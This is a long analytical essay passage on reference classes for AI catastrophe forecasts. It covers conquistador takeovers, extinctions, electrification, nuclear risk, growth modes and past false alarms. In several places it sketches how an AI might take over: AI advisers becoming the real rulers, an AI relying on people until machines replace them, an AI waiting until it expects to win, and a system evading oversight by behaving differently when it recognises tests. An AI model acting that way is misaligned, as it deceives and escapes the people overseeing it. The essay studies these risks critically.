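Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and two years later took the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, arranged to meet the emperor and took him hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and some of his opponents had more cannons than he did, but by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean.

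Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region with only moderate advantages in technology, strategy and diplomacy. If so, an AI might take over without inventing any fantastic weapon. Such conquests count against the view that an AI would first need more power than everyone else combined.

But the winning side in Mexico was large. At the final assault on the capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. Kokotajlo recognises this, and suggests that an AI takeover might begin as a conflict between groups of people, one of which has AI advisers that gradually become its real rulers.

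Several readers objected that European diseases, more than Spanish skill, defeated the Aztecs and the Incas. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled the city, that it struck his allies as well, and that disease played no part in Afonso's victories. This reply works better for Mexico than for Peru, where smallpox had probably killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths led to the civil war that he exploited. Pizarro's men would have been heavily outnumbered even if disease had killed nine Incas in ten, but losing its rulers also weakens a state. If a small force can conquer only amid such disorder, the cases apply to AI only if the world is already in disorder or the AI can cause it.

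### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his cases. He argues that three such conquests from one small region in one short period are unlikely to be a coincidence, and that dozens of lesser successes followed. He had not heard of Afonso when he began writing, but he predicted from the first two cases that a third would exist and found it the same morning. That is some evidence of a pattern, but he was looking for another success, and he could have found a failure just as quickly if he had looked for one.

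He also says that the conquistadors did not have many failed attempts. The record of Spanish expeditions in the Americas suggests otherwise:

- Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, set out for Florida in 1527 with about 600 people. Four of them reached Mexico City in 1536.
- The Welsers, a German banking house, tried to colonise Venezuela between 1529 and 1546. Vergara and Quiroz (2024), in *Extending Conquest History*, suggest that the project failed because it was too large.
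- Pedro de Alvarado took about 700 men to seize Quito in 1534. Nearly all of them joined Pizarro and his partner Diego de Almagro, who paid Alvarado to give up his claim.
- Hernando de Soto landed in Florida in 1539 with more than 600 people and died three years later without founding a colony.
- Francisco Vásquez de Coronado marched north from Mexico in 1540. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Adventurers Head North*, his men burned towns and killed residents, but they never found the wealth they wanted.

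Adding these five cases changes the record from three successes in three attempts to three in eight. That is still not a base rate, because nobody chose the cases by a rule. It is also unclear what counts as one attempt. Afonso is one success if a whole career counts as an attempt, but if each campaign counts separately, his failure to capture Aden in 1513 has to be included too.

A defender of Kokotajlo could reply that most of these expeditions had no empire to capture. Vergara and Quiroz explain that the Inca state had already organised most people in the central Andes to meet its demands, so whoever controlled the state could use that system. The Mapuche of Chile lived in small self-contained towns whose peacetime chiefs had limited authority, and they still controlled their territory in 1640, about a century after the Spanish arrived. Restricting the class to large American empires leaves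 two successes in two attempts. The restriction is fair because a forecaster could have seen the difference beforehand and can explain why it matters. She then has to decide whether the world today is more like the Inca Empire or the Mapuche towns. Today's world has nearly 200 governments and no single ruler to capture, but most of those governments rely on the same few suppliers of software and chips.

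Famous conquests also receive more attention than failures. Vergara and Quiroz observe that scholars have concentrated on the Aztec and Inca empires, and welcome recent work on less successful ventures. The Spectator (2025) reviews Simon Park's *Wreckers*, which presents early European exploration as a story of disasters.

The record also leaves out attacks that never took place. The political scientist Jason Sharman disputes the theory that military innovation explains Europe's expansion. According to that theory, as Kinkel (2019) summarises it in *Empires of the Weak*, a review of Sharman's book, guns and new fortresses forced rulers to build larger, better-trained armies and the bureaucracies to run them. In *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman argues that before the Industrial Revolution Europeans owed their expansion to local allies and especially to their deference to powerful states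 elsewhere. The importance of allies supports Kokotajlo's emphasis on diplomacy. Because of their deference, small European forces often avoided fights they would have lost, so their success rate in the fights they chose exaggerates how vulnerable states were in general. But an AI might also wait until it expected to win, in which case the success rate in chosen fights would be the relevant one.

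### Design, competition and dependence

People train AI systems, test them and choose which versions to release, whereas mammoths had no such control over the humans who hunted them, nor the Aztecs over Cortés. Barnett (2024), in *Against most AI risk analogies*, expects future systems to share many human concepts because they learn from human data, and to enter society gradually, in roles that people have created for them. Freitas-Groff also gives human design as a reason the species figures could be too high. He leans towards thinking they are too low, though, because an AI's absolute level of intelligence may matter as well as its lead over humans.

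The usual reply is that people can train a system without knowing what they have produced. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, whom Barnett quotes, contrasts AI systems with Google Maps, whose programmers decided what it should do and wrote the code to do it. Developers of AI systems mostly select for behaviour they can observe, so they may select a system that behaves well in tests for reasons that won't hold later. How often this happens depends on training and testing methods, and past extinctions of mammals provide no evidence about those.

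AI also did not evolve in competition with humans for food and territory, so it may have no drive to spread. Freitas-Groff answers that in predation, disease and over-harvesting, a species uses an ecosystem without regard for its neighbours, and AI could use resources the same way. People did not need to hate or even compete with the animals they wiped out, so hostility is unnecessary. But this argument assumes that AI would want to expand, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

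Africa lost a smaller proportion of its large animals than Australia or the Americas did, perhaps because African animals had evolved alongside humans and learned to avoid them. This offers some support to people who think a gradual arrival of AI would give society time to adapt, although the animals had hundreds of thousands of years to do so.

The third difference is that AI needs power stations, chip factories and people to run them, whereas humans could live without mammoths. An AI that killed everyone soon after gaining power would probably cut off its own supplies, which is a good reason to think the species figures overstate the chance of early extinction. It gives less reason to doubt a takeover. Cortés depended on his local allies until he had won, and the Spanish then broke their treaties with them. An AI could similarly rely on people until machines could do their work.

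### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Barnett thinks people should largely stop relying on analogies for AI risk. His examples compare AI with an alien species, an engineered virus, nuclear weapons and the sorcerer's apprentice. He thinks people often choose such comparisons for the image they evoke. Cotra once repeated a comparison between training AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but attack its owner as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever.

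He accepts that the chimpanzee example shows it is logically possible for a carefully raised creature to turn out to be dangerous. He denies that the example makes this plausible for AI, and asks for detailed arguments about AI systems.

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* illustrates the form of such arguments with cigarettes: governments regulate cigarettes, AI resembles cigarettes in that it might do more harm than good, and so governments should regulate AI. The conclusion follows only if AI and cigarettes are similar enough in the relevant ways. Retrievers resemble AI in that people selected them for good behaviour over many generations. An adult chimpanzee resembles the AI that people fear in that it can overpower its keeper. Neither animal is more intelligent than its owner, so both comparisons leave out the feature of AI that causes most of the concern.

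One reader replied that Barnett's own picture of the future has a similar weakness. Barnett calls it a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends", but he still has to judge informally which trends matter and how they will continue. The reader called this "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". That is a fair criticism of the picture, which Barnett says is not an argument. It is a weaker criticism of his request for detailed arguments, because critics can check those one step at a time.

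Another answer to Barnett is to replace single analogies with systematic reference classes. Someone who has to include every animal that meets a stated rule can't consider only the chimpanzee. Critics object that this approach leads to "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing classes that favour its own view. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that listing them at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. In his species table, for example, every figure above 10% comes from treating humans as the only relevant case or as one of only four great ape genera.

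This improves on an isolated analogy but only partly removes the problem of selection, because someone still has to choose the columns and decide how to weight them. Freitas-Groff published his weights and invited readers to try others, so critics can see exactly where they disagree with him.

### One arrival, many extinctions

The losses in the table all followed the spread of one species. Although the figures cover the fate of many species, they measure how much damage one newcomer did, and a forecaster needs to know how often newcomers do such damage. For that purpose, the class contains one event. Jeffreys's formula gives 1.5/(*n* + 1) for a record with one event, compared with the earlier 0.5/(*n* + 1) for a record with none.

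| Which newcomers count | *n* | Estimated chance that the next one causes widespread extinctions |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 1 | 75% |
| Great apes | 8 | 17% |
| All primates | 450 | 0.3% |

The three estimates differ by a factor of more than 200 because they depend on different judgments about which living animals resemble AI. More data on extinct mammals would therefore not narrow the gap.

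A historian could calculate how often small human forces defeated human states by listing every expedition of fewer than 2,000 soldiers against a state between 1400 and 1800, regardless of outcome, and counting the successes. To apply the result to AI, a forecaster would still have to argue separately that AI systems would have comparable aims, allies and opportunities.

Neither comparison therefore gives a usable frequency for AI catastrophe or takeover. They do show that a more capable newcomer can destroy other species without meaning to, and that a small force can gain control of a much larger society without overwhelming technology. A forecaster who puts the risk near zero because she thinks such things cannot happen is mistaken, but she can't use these precedents to choose between 1% and 30%.

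## Comparing AI with earlier technologies

Earlier technologies are in some ways a closer match for AI than mammoths or empires, because companies design AI, sell it and have to obey laws about it. But counting the inventions that did not cause extinction gave estimates that differed by a factor of ten, so forecasters have also looked at the effects earlier technologies did have. They make three main comparisons, which lead to quite different predictions.

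| Reference class | Members | Prediction for AI | Feature of AI that it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Steam, electricity, computers | Large effects that take decades to arrive | Useful in most industries, once people reorganise their work |
| Dangerous technologies | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Accidents, close calls and partial control | Destructive power that rival states want |
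| Changes in economic growth | Farming, industry | A sudden and very large speed-up | Able to do people's work, including research |

### Electric motors and factory floors

The best-known argument from general-purpose technologies is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal, so a normal technology can still matter a great deal. They describe four stages by which a technology reaches society: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use the products, and organisations change how they work. In their view, benefits and risks come mainly from use, so even a sudden breakthrough in methods would leave decades to adapt.

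Their main example is the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that electricity did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else gained little. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the machines to follow the order of production, and changed how they hired and trained workers. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) traces the surge in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to these new factories. Steam had taken even longer. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, and the IMF (2025) cites the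 historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that the gains came only after 1830.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays for AI wherever mistakes are costly. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads. Organisations also rely on unwritten knowledge, so developers may have to repeat the process in each industry or even each company.

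This class has only three or four members, so it supports an estimate of "decades" better than any particular number of decades. Steam and electricity also had very different physical requirements from AI. They needed new buildings and machines, whereas most offices already have the computers that AI runs on.

### Four years of data on AI use

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, reached a mass public with ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which reports national surveys of American adults, generative AI reached a similar level of use at work in a third of the time personal computers took. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, estimates that AI took two years to reach the adoption rate that the internet reached in about five. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a personal computer was expensive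 and a chatbot is cheap or free, and that counting users doesn't measure how much they use the technology.

Measures of how deeply people use AI look much less dramatic. The first four rows below come from the tracker, and the last two from a US Census Bureau survey of businesses, as reported in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* and Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

| Measure | Date | Share |
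|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI | August 2026 | 60.8% |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | August 2026 | 40.5% |
| Work hours spent using it | August 2026 | 5.3% |
| Work hours saved by using it | August 2026 | 2.1% |
| Businesses that use AI in any function | Autumn 2026 | 24.6% |
| Businesses reporting that AI had not changed their total employment | Winter 2025–26 | 95.7% |

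Other surveys found similar results. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Far more of their firms used AI (69%), but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow". According to the St. Louis Fed's summary of their work, more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half.

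The trend is less clear. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports that the tracker's figure for use at work was 40.7% in November 2025 and 45.2% in May 2026. The fall to 40.5% by August may be noise, but the figures show no sign of rapid growth over those nine months. Use by businesses rose more clearly, from 17.3% to 24.6% in about a year. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the figure is 40.7%, according to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

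So far, the data fit both the slow pace that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted and the opposing view. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that history would lead us to expect a delay in productivity gains even from a technology that later transforms the economy. In 1886, four years after Edison's power station opened, American factories had hardly any electric motors. Also, if future AI systems can solve the problems that hold up their own use, today's delay is a poor guide to how quickly people will adopt them.

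Data on AI's abilities don't settle the question either. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities improve rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. Fast progress with shallow use is some evidence for their view, because it suggests that limited ability was not the main obstacle to adoption.

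### The position in November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have since become more interested in the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In the 2025 guide they argued that it would not lead to superintelligence, because an AI system can't remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

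In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation that will try to measure progress towards it. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. AI has advanced rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to check, and they see a growing gap between these and open-ended tasks. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by AI agents.

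Kapoor and colleagues also now treat obstacles as problems to work on. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they want to know whether trials could safely become faster. If reformers shorten such delays in many fields, estimates based on past delays will be too long, and institutions will have less time to adapt than the original essay predicted.

Even a reliable forecast of slow adoption would not show that catastrophic risk is low. An AI system could escape its developer's control, or help a terrorist design a virus, before hospitals and law firms had adopted it. The guide acknowledges that its economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and that a reader can accept one without the other. Its safety argument is that people can control AI through measures such as monitoring and limits on access. The history of electrification provides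 no evidence about whether such measures would work. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves reject the industrial revolution as a reference class for losing control of AI.

### Nuclear accidents and near misses

People who worry about AI's destructive power usually compare AI to nuclear weapons. The history of these weapons provides evidence about how often those who have them come close to disaster and how well governments limit who has them.

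The US Defense Department has acknowledged 32 serious accidents involving its nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. There have also been false warnings of attack. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Yet no accident has caused a nuclear explosion, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945.

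Those 81 years sound reassuring, but many different levels of risk could have produced them.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3% | 8% | 95% |

The peaceful record is only about twice as likely with a yearly risk of 0.1% as with a risk of 1%, so we can't infer from it whether a nuclear war in the next century is unlikely or more likely than not. The years also weren't independent tests, because only one country had the bomb for the first four, and peace depended on the same two governments for decades afterwards.

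Counting near misses instead of years barely lowers the upper limit on the risk of nuclear war. A 2014 list from the think tank Chatham House has 13 cases between 1962 and 2002. If none of 13 near misses led to war, the 95% upper limit on the chance that each would do so is 21%. With 13 near misses in 81 years, that gives an upper limit of about 3.3% a year, close to the 3.6% from counting the years alone. To get a lower number, a forecaster has to judge from the details how close each case came to war. If each had a 5% chance of leading to war, the average risk was about 0.8% a year. Someone who thinks the safeguards worked as designed will choose a lower figure than someone who thinks Petrov's colleagues might have reported an attack.

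Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is a better comparison for accidents with ordinary AI products. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, and because accidents did most of their damage close to home, many countries turned against the technology. This class does have a measurable rate. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 years in total, with two very large releases of radioactive material, at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about one per 10,000 reactor-years, and neither accident killed anywhere near 10% of humanity. The comparison is reasonable for AI whose failures stay local, such as a system that runs a factory badly, but much weaker for a system that can copy itself across the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI, where the comparison with nuclear weapons is most natural.

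### Keeping nuclear weapons to a few countries

The record of international control of nuclear weapons is better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa built a few and then dismantled them. But control came late. The Soviet Union rejected a 1946 American plan for an international authority over nuclear work, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968, when five countries had already tested a bomb.

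Much of this success was possible because making a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that produce them are large, expensive and hard to hide. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file that someone can copy in minutes. The closest equivalent to enriched uranium is probably the advanced chips used for training, which only a few factories can make. The nuclear record therefore gives more hope for controlling chips than for controlling finished models.

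Biological weapons are easier to hide than nuclear weapons, and the record of compliance is worse. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them, then secretly expanded its programme. A forecaster who uses only the nuclear treaty will therefore be too optimistic about agreements whose violations are hard to detect. Neither treaty provides much evidence about the risk of an AI takeover, because nuclear and biological weapons do not try to escape human control.

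### Foraging, farming and industry

In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson fitted a series of curves to a much longer record, estimates of world output over two million years. He found three growth modes, which are long periods in which the economy doubled at a roughly steady rate. Each new mode was more than a hundred times faster than the previous one.

| Growth mode | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
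|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |
| A fourth mode with a similar speed-up | 9 to 16 days | 144 to 246 times |

Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each mode, and Hanson tentatively concluded from this that a fourth mode could begin within the next century. He thinks machines able to replace human workers are a likely cause. An economy needs both people and equipment, and people take about two decades to raise. If factories could produce the workers too, the economy could grow as fast as factories can build more factories and machines.

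The forecast depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Hanson's model treats the present as a mixture of farming and industry, and projects that the economy will double every 6.3 years once industry has fully taken over. The world economy has never doubled that fast. At the recent growth rate of about 3% a year, it doubles in about 23 years. Using that figure changes the forecast for the next mode from 9–16 days to between five weeks and seven months. The figures for foragers are even rougher, because they rely on guesses about how many people were alive.

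A larger difficulty is that three modes provide only two transitions. A standard 95% prediction interval for the next speed-up, calculated from 246 and 144 on a logarithmic scale, runs from about 0.5 to about 70,000, so the two transitions are compatible with the growth rate halving and with almost any acceleration. Two numbers are often similar by chance, so the similarity between 246 and 144 is weak evidence of a pattern.

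Long-run trends have also misled people. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a formula to two thousand years of population estimates, which implied that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about ten years, and when the date passed last month, a little over eight billion people were alive. The formula fitted the past well, but it relied on larger populations always growing faster, and families chose to have fewer children.

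A causal argument can support the same forecast without the curve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. Suppose that human research effort is 100 units and grows by 4% a year, and that AI contributes 1 unit and grows tenfold each year. Over three years, the total rises from 101 to 114, then 208, then 1,112. Growth is modest until AI's share rivals the human share, then accelerates sharply. The paper concludes that this could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. The step from research effort to progress is the weak point, because researchers also need experiments, and adding analysts does not shorten a two-year drug trial in proportion.

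These comparisons do not give a probability of catastrophe, but the earlier transitions give some reason for concern about who would benefit from a new one. Farmers displaced most foragers and industrial states colonised much of the world, although the winners in both cases were people.

### Whether AI can leave the class

Hanson's forecast and the electricity comparison conflict because they rest on different assumptions about what AI replaces. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues for treating AI as an exception, because AI systems can already act without human intervention and no previous technology could speed up its own development in this way. Earlier inventions did help people to invent, and *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with the microscope as well as with the light bulb and the dynamo. But an AI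 system that does research might not need a scientist to operate it, as a microscope does.

Critics object that this exemption cannot be tested. A defender can answer evidence that past technologies spread slowly by saying that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way round the delays, and if current AI hasn't done so, that the argument is about later systems. Critics say any base rate can be dismissed this way, by imagining a system powerful enough to break the comparison. They add that historians still disagree about the causes of events that are fully documented in archives, so predictions about an unprecedented system, made from general reasoning, deserve even less confidence. Some defenders are equally suspicious of the other side. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, attributes their essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true.

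Defenders have a good answer in principle, because a forecaster should leave a reference class when the causes differ. In 1940 the record of chemical explosives would have been a terrible guide to the largest possible bomb. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima was more than a thousand times as powerful as any conventional bomb of the war. Physicists had a specific reason to expect such a large increase, and they could test it in steps. They had split the uranium atom by the end of 1938 and produced a controlled chain reaction in 1942, well before anyone set off a nuclear weapon.

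Nuclear power shows how a similar argument can fail. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear fuel was unlike any earlier fuel, but most of the cost of nuclear electricity comes from building the power station, and the difference in fuel did not reduce that cost.

Forecasters can apply the same test to AI by considering each cause of delay separately. Electrification took decades because factory owners had to design new layouts, train workers, replace buildings and learn by trial and error. AI agents could plausibly do much of the design and some of the training. They would have less effect on how long it takes to put up a building, pass a law or find out whether a drug is safe after five years. The case for expecting AI to spread faster than earlier technologies is therefore stronger in software and office work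 than in construction or medicine.

The speed of AI adoption could favour one side over the other. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the power used to drive machinery in American factories in 1899 and more than half by 1919. Generative AI now accounts for about 5% of work hours, which is not an equivalent measure but allows a rough comparison. If that share reached half by the early 2030s, with AI agents doing most of the work of installing AI, it would strongly support the defenders. If it were still around 10% in 2036 despite far better models, it would support the critics.

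AI research provides an earlier test of the claim that self-improvement makes AI an exception. If the claim is right, progress should accelerate as AI takes over more of the work, even after allowing for growth in staff and computing power. The kind of open-ended research that reviewers rejected in Kapoor and colleagues' first test should also become good enough for other scientists to build on. If AI did nearly all of the research and progress did not speed up, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

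The most relevant evidence on catastrophic risk is whether the outside limits Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, such as restricted access and human oversight, hold as AI improves. If more capable systems kept getting past these limits in realistic tests, electricity and computing would be the wrong reference class for that part of the risk. The case for exempting AI from that class would weaken if the limits held against each new generation, though a system that recognised the tests might behave differently outside them.

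A forecaster who has good reason not to use earlier technologies as the reference class for AI still needs a way to estimate the probability. Physicists did not have to estimate the energy of a nuclear bomb from chemical explosives, because they had a theory from which they could calculate the energy of a chain reaction. Nobody has a comparable theory of when people lose control of AI, so rejecting a low base rate is not enough to justify a high probability.

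## Using past false alarms as a base rate

Sceptics about AI risk often use past warnings, rather than past inventions, as their reference class. They argue that people have predicted catastrophe many times, that the predictions failed, and that warnings about AI belong to the same class. The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026), for example, says that dire predictions have accompanied every supposedly dangerous advance.

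Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, gives examples of false alarms about war. After the First World War, a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said the world was moving unavoidably towards nuclear war. An article on the website Human Progress compares Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. The article asks what date would have to pass before Yudkowsky admitted he was wrong, which is a fair question because nobody can score a prediction that has no deadline.

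Ehrlich and Morgenthau predicted disaster as a certainty, so they were wrong when it didn't happen. The AI warning that Mueller mentions is of a 10% chance of human extinction within a decade, which ten safe years would not refute. If people had warned of five independent dangers, each with a 10% chance of happening, there would be a 59% chance that none happened.

In a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, the investor Marc Andreessen made the broader claim that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. He accepts that some of these technologies did have bad results. If he is right, a panic about AI is no evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Suppose 5 of 100 new technologies are seriously dangerous and people panic about all 100. A technology that people panic about then has a 5% chance of being seriously dangerous, the same as new technologies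 in general. Andreessen's claim would therefore be a reason to ignore the panic and estimate the risk some other way, but not to lower the estimate.

### Alexander's reply

In 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander responded to a version of the argument which held that AI would be safe because coffee turned out to be safe, even though kings and queens once feared coffee houses as breeding grounds for revolution. He wrote that people have also worried about things that did happen, and asked how anyone knows that AI isn't more like those. He added that even the coffee example is wrong, because people who met in coffee houses did help bring about revolutions in England and France.

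He then looked for a version of the argument that works. It might mean that most technologies turn out well, but people also use it with examples that aren't technologies, such as overpopulation and global cooling. It might mean that the world never ends, but those two warnings were about mass deaths, which have happened many times. Or it might only mean that worried people can be mistaken, which is an objection only to someone who is completely certain of disaster.

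A more promising reading is that each example reminds listeners of many other false alarms. This helps only if false alarms are more common than real dangers that people ignored, and Alexander lists several ignored dangers, including tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin. He thinks that either nobody has shown which are more common or nobody could. An example drawn at random from all past warnings would be weak evidence, but one the speaker picked because it supports his side provides almost none, since everyone already knew that at least one false alarm must exist.

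Alexander admits that people on his own side argue the same way. The AI researcher Stuart Russell points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. That story doesn't show that superintelligent AI is possible, just as the coffee story doesn't show that AI is safe. In another post, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander responds to a low base rate by citing the roughly 100% extinction rate of early human species. He does this to show that anyone who proposes a base rate has to explain why it is better than the alternatives.

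Alexander's reply works well against single examples, but it doesn't address what a careful count of past warnings would show. Two forecasting researchers had already tried to make such a count in another field.

### Twenty-six environmental alarms

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who ran the experiment on predicting conflicts from similar cases, used the same method to forecast the outcome of warnings about global warming. They describe the results in *Forecasting global climate change* (2014). The work had four steps.

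1. They searched the literature and asked experts with different views to nominate similar situations. Their question asked for cases of "widespread alarm" over predictions of serious harm that people could avert only at considerable cost.
2. They screened 71 nominations and kept 26. The outcome had to be known, and the warning had to forecast a human catastrophe caused by people's effects on the physical environment. Scientists, politicians and the media had to have endorsed it, and someone had to have called for strong action.
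3. Green and Armstrong each coded every case separately. They scored a forecast +1 if it was accurate, 0 if there was little or no effect, and −1 if the effect was in the opposite direction. They also recorded how people had made the forecast, whether governments acted, and whether the policies did good or harm.
4. They used a mechanical rule, chosen in advance, to turn the outcomes of the 26 cases into a forecast.

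Green and Armstrong's list of 26 alarms runs from Thomas Malthus's 1798 prediction of famine to a 2008 scare about mobile phone masts and cancer. They found that none of the forecasts was accurate, and that governments acted on 23 of them and did harm in 20. They predicted that the alarm about global warming would also fade, after causing more harm. With no true alarms in 26, Jeffreys's formula gives a 1.9% chance that the next one is true, and the 95% upper limit on the rate of true alarms is 11%.

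They also made a separate forecast, assuming no change, that global temperatures would stay within half a degree Celsius of the 2013 average until 2113. In the satellite record they chose for checking the forecast, 2024 was already about three-quarters of a degree warmer than 2013.

### Power lines and radon

In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Andrew Gelman found the general approach appealing and checked the two cases he knew something about. One was the fear that power lines cause childhood leukaemia, which Green and Armstrong had coded −1. That would mean power lines prevent cancer. Gelman thought the consensus was that they have no effect, so the code should have been 0. Changing the code doesn't change the number of true alarms.

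The other mistake concerns radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Gelman had worked on a large study of it in the 1990s. Green and Armstrong coded the forecast that radon causes lung cancer −1 as well, although most experts believe it causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. They also coded the government's response as harmful. The government mainly advised people to test their homes and fix those with high levels, and Gelman guessed that most observers would say this saved lives at a reasonable cost.

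Gelman also objected that the harms from power lines and radon were limited from the start, whereas warnings about global warming include melting ice caps and flooded countries. He was open to using small risks to learn about large ones, but only if the forecaster made that extrapolation an explicit part of the model. One of his readers noticed that Green and Armstrong had coded all 26 forecasts as 0 or −1, and none as +1.

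Several other codes are doubtful too. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 warnings that critics had called false alarms, some of which are also on Green and Armstrong's list. They checked each warning against reviews by international scientific bodies, then national ones, and used journal articles where there were no reviews.

| Warning | Green and Armstrong's verdict | Hansen and Tickner's verdict |
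|---|---|---|
| Radon in homes | Small effect or none | Real risk |
| CFC gases and the ozone layer | Poorly understood | Real risk |
| Acid rain | Little damage | Real risk |
| Second-hand smoke and lung cancer | Serious harm not supported | Real risk |
| Mercury in fish | Based on overly strict safety limits | Real risk |
| Mad cow disease in humans | Link to beef unconfirmed | Undecided |
| Electromagnetic fields | No link to ill health | Undecided |

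Counting the five real risks as true alarms raises the base rate from zero to 5 in 26, or 19%. Green and Armstrong also deny that lead from car exhausts did any harm, despite strong evidence that it damaged children's brains. Correcting that entry raises the rate to 6 in 26, or 23%. An earlier summary, *Effects and outcomes of the global warming alarm* (Green and Armstrong, 2010), reported that the findings did not seem to depend on which cases were included. This is not reassuring, because the findings depend on how the cases were coded, and removing cases from a list with no true alarms always leaves a list with no true alarms.

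Hansen and Tickner reached nearly the opposite result. Of their 88 cases, they classed 28 as real risks and 32 as undecided, and confirmed only four as false alarms, including the US vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976. But they counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted on it and there was strong evidence of safety. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism is therefore not among the four, although large studies found no link. A "real risk" may also be much smaller than people feared. Acid rain damaged some sensitive forests but is not known to have harmed most American forests. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

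### Why lists of alarms lean towards false ones

Part of the problem is that Green and Armstrong chose the cases and judged the outcomes themselves. According to *Research to date on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm* (Armstrong, Green and Soon, 2011), the team had already concluded that the warming alarm was an "anti-scientific political movement" when they began looking for similar cases. But even neutral researchers would have trouble with a class of "alarms".

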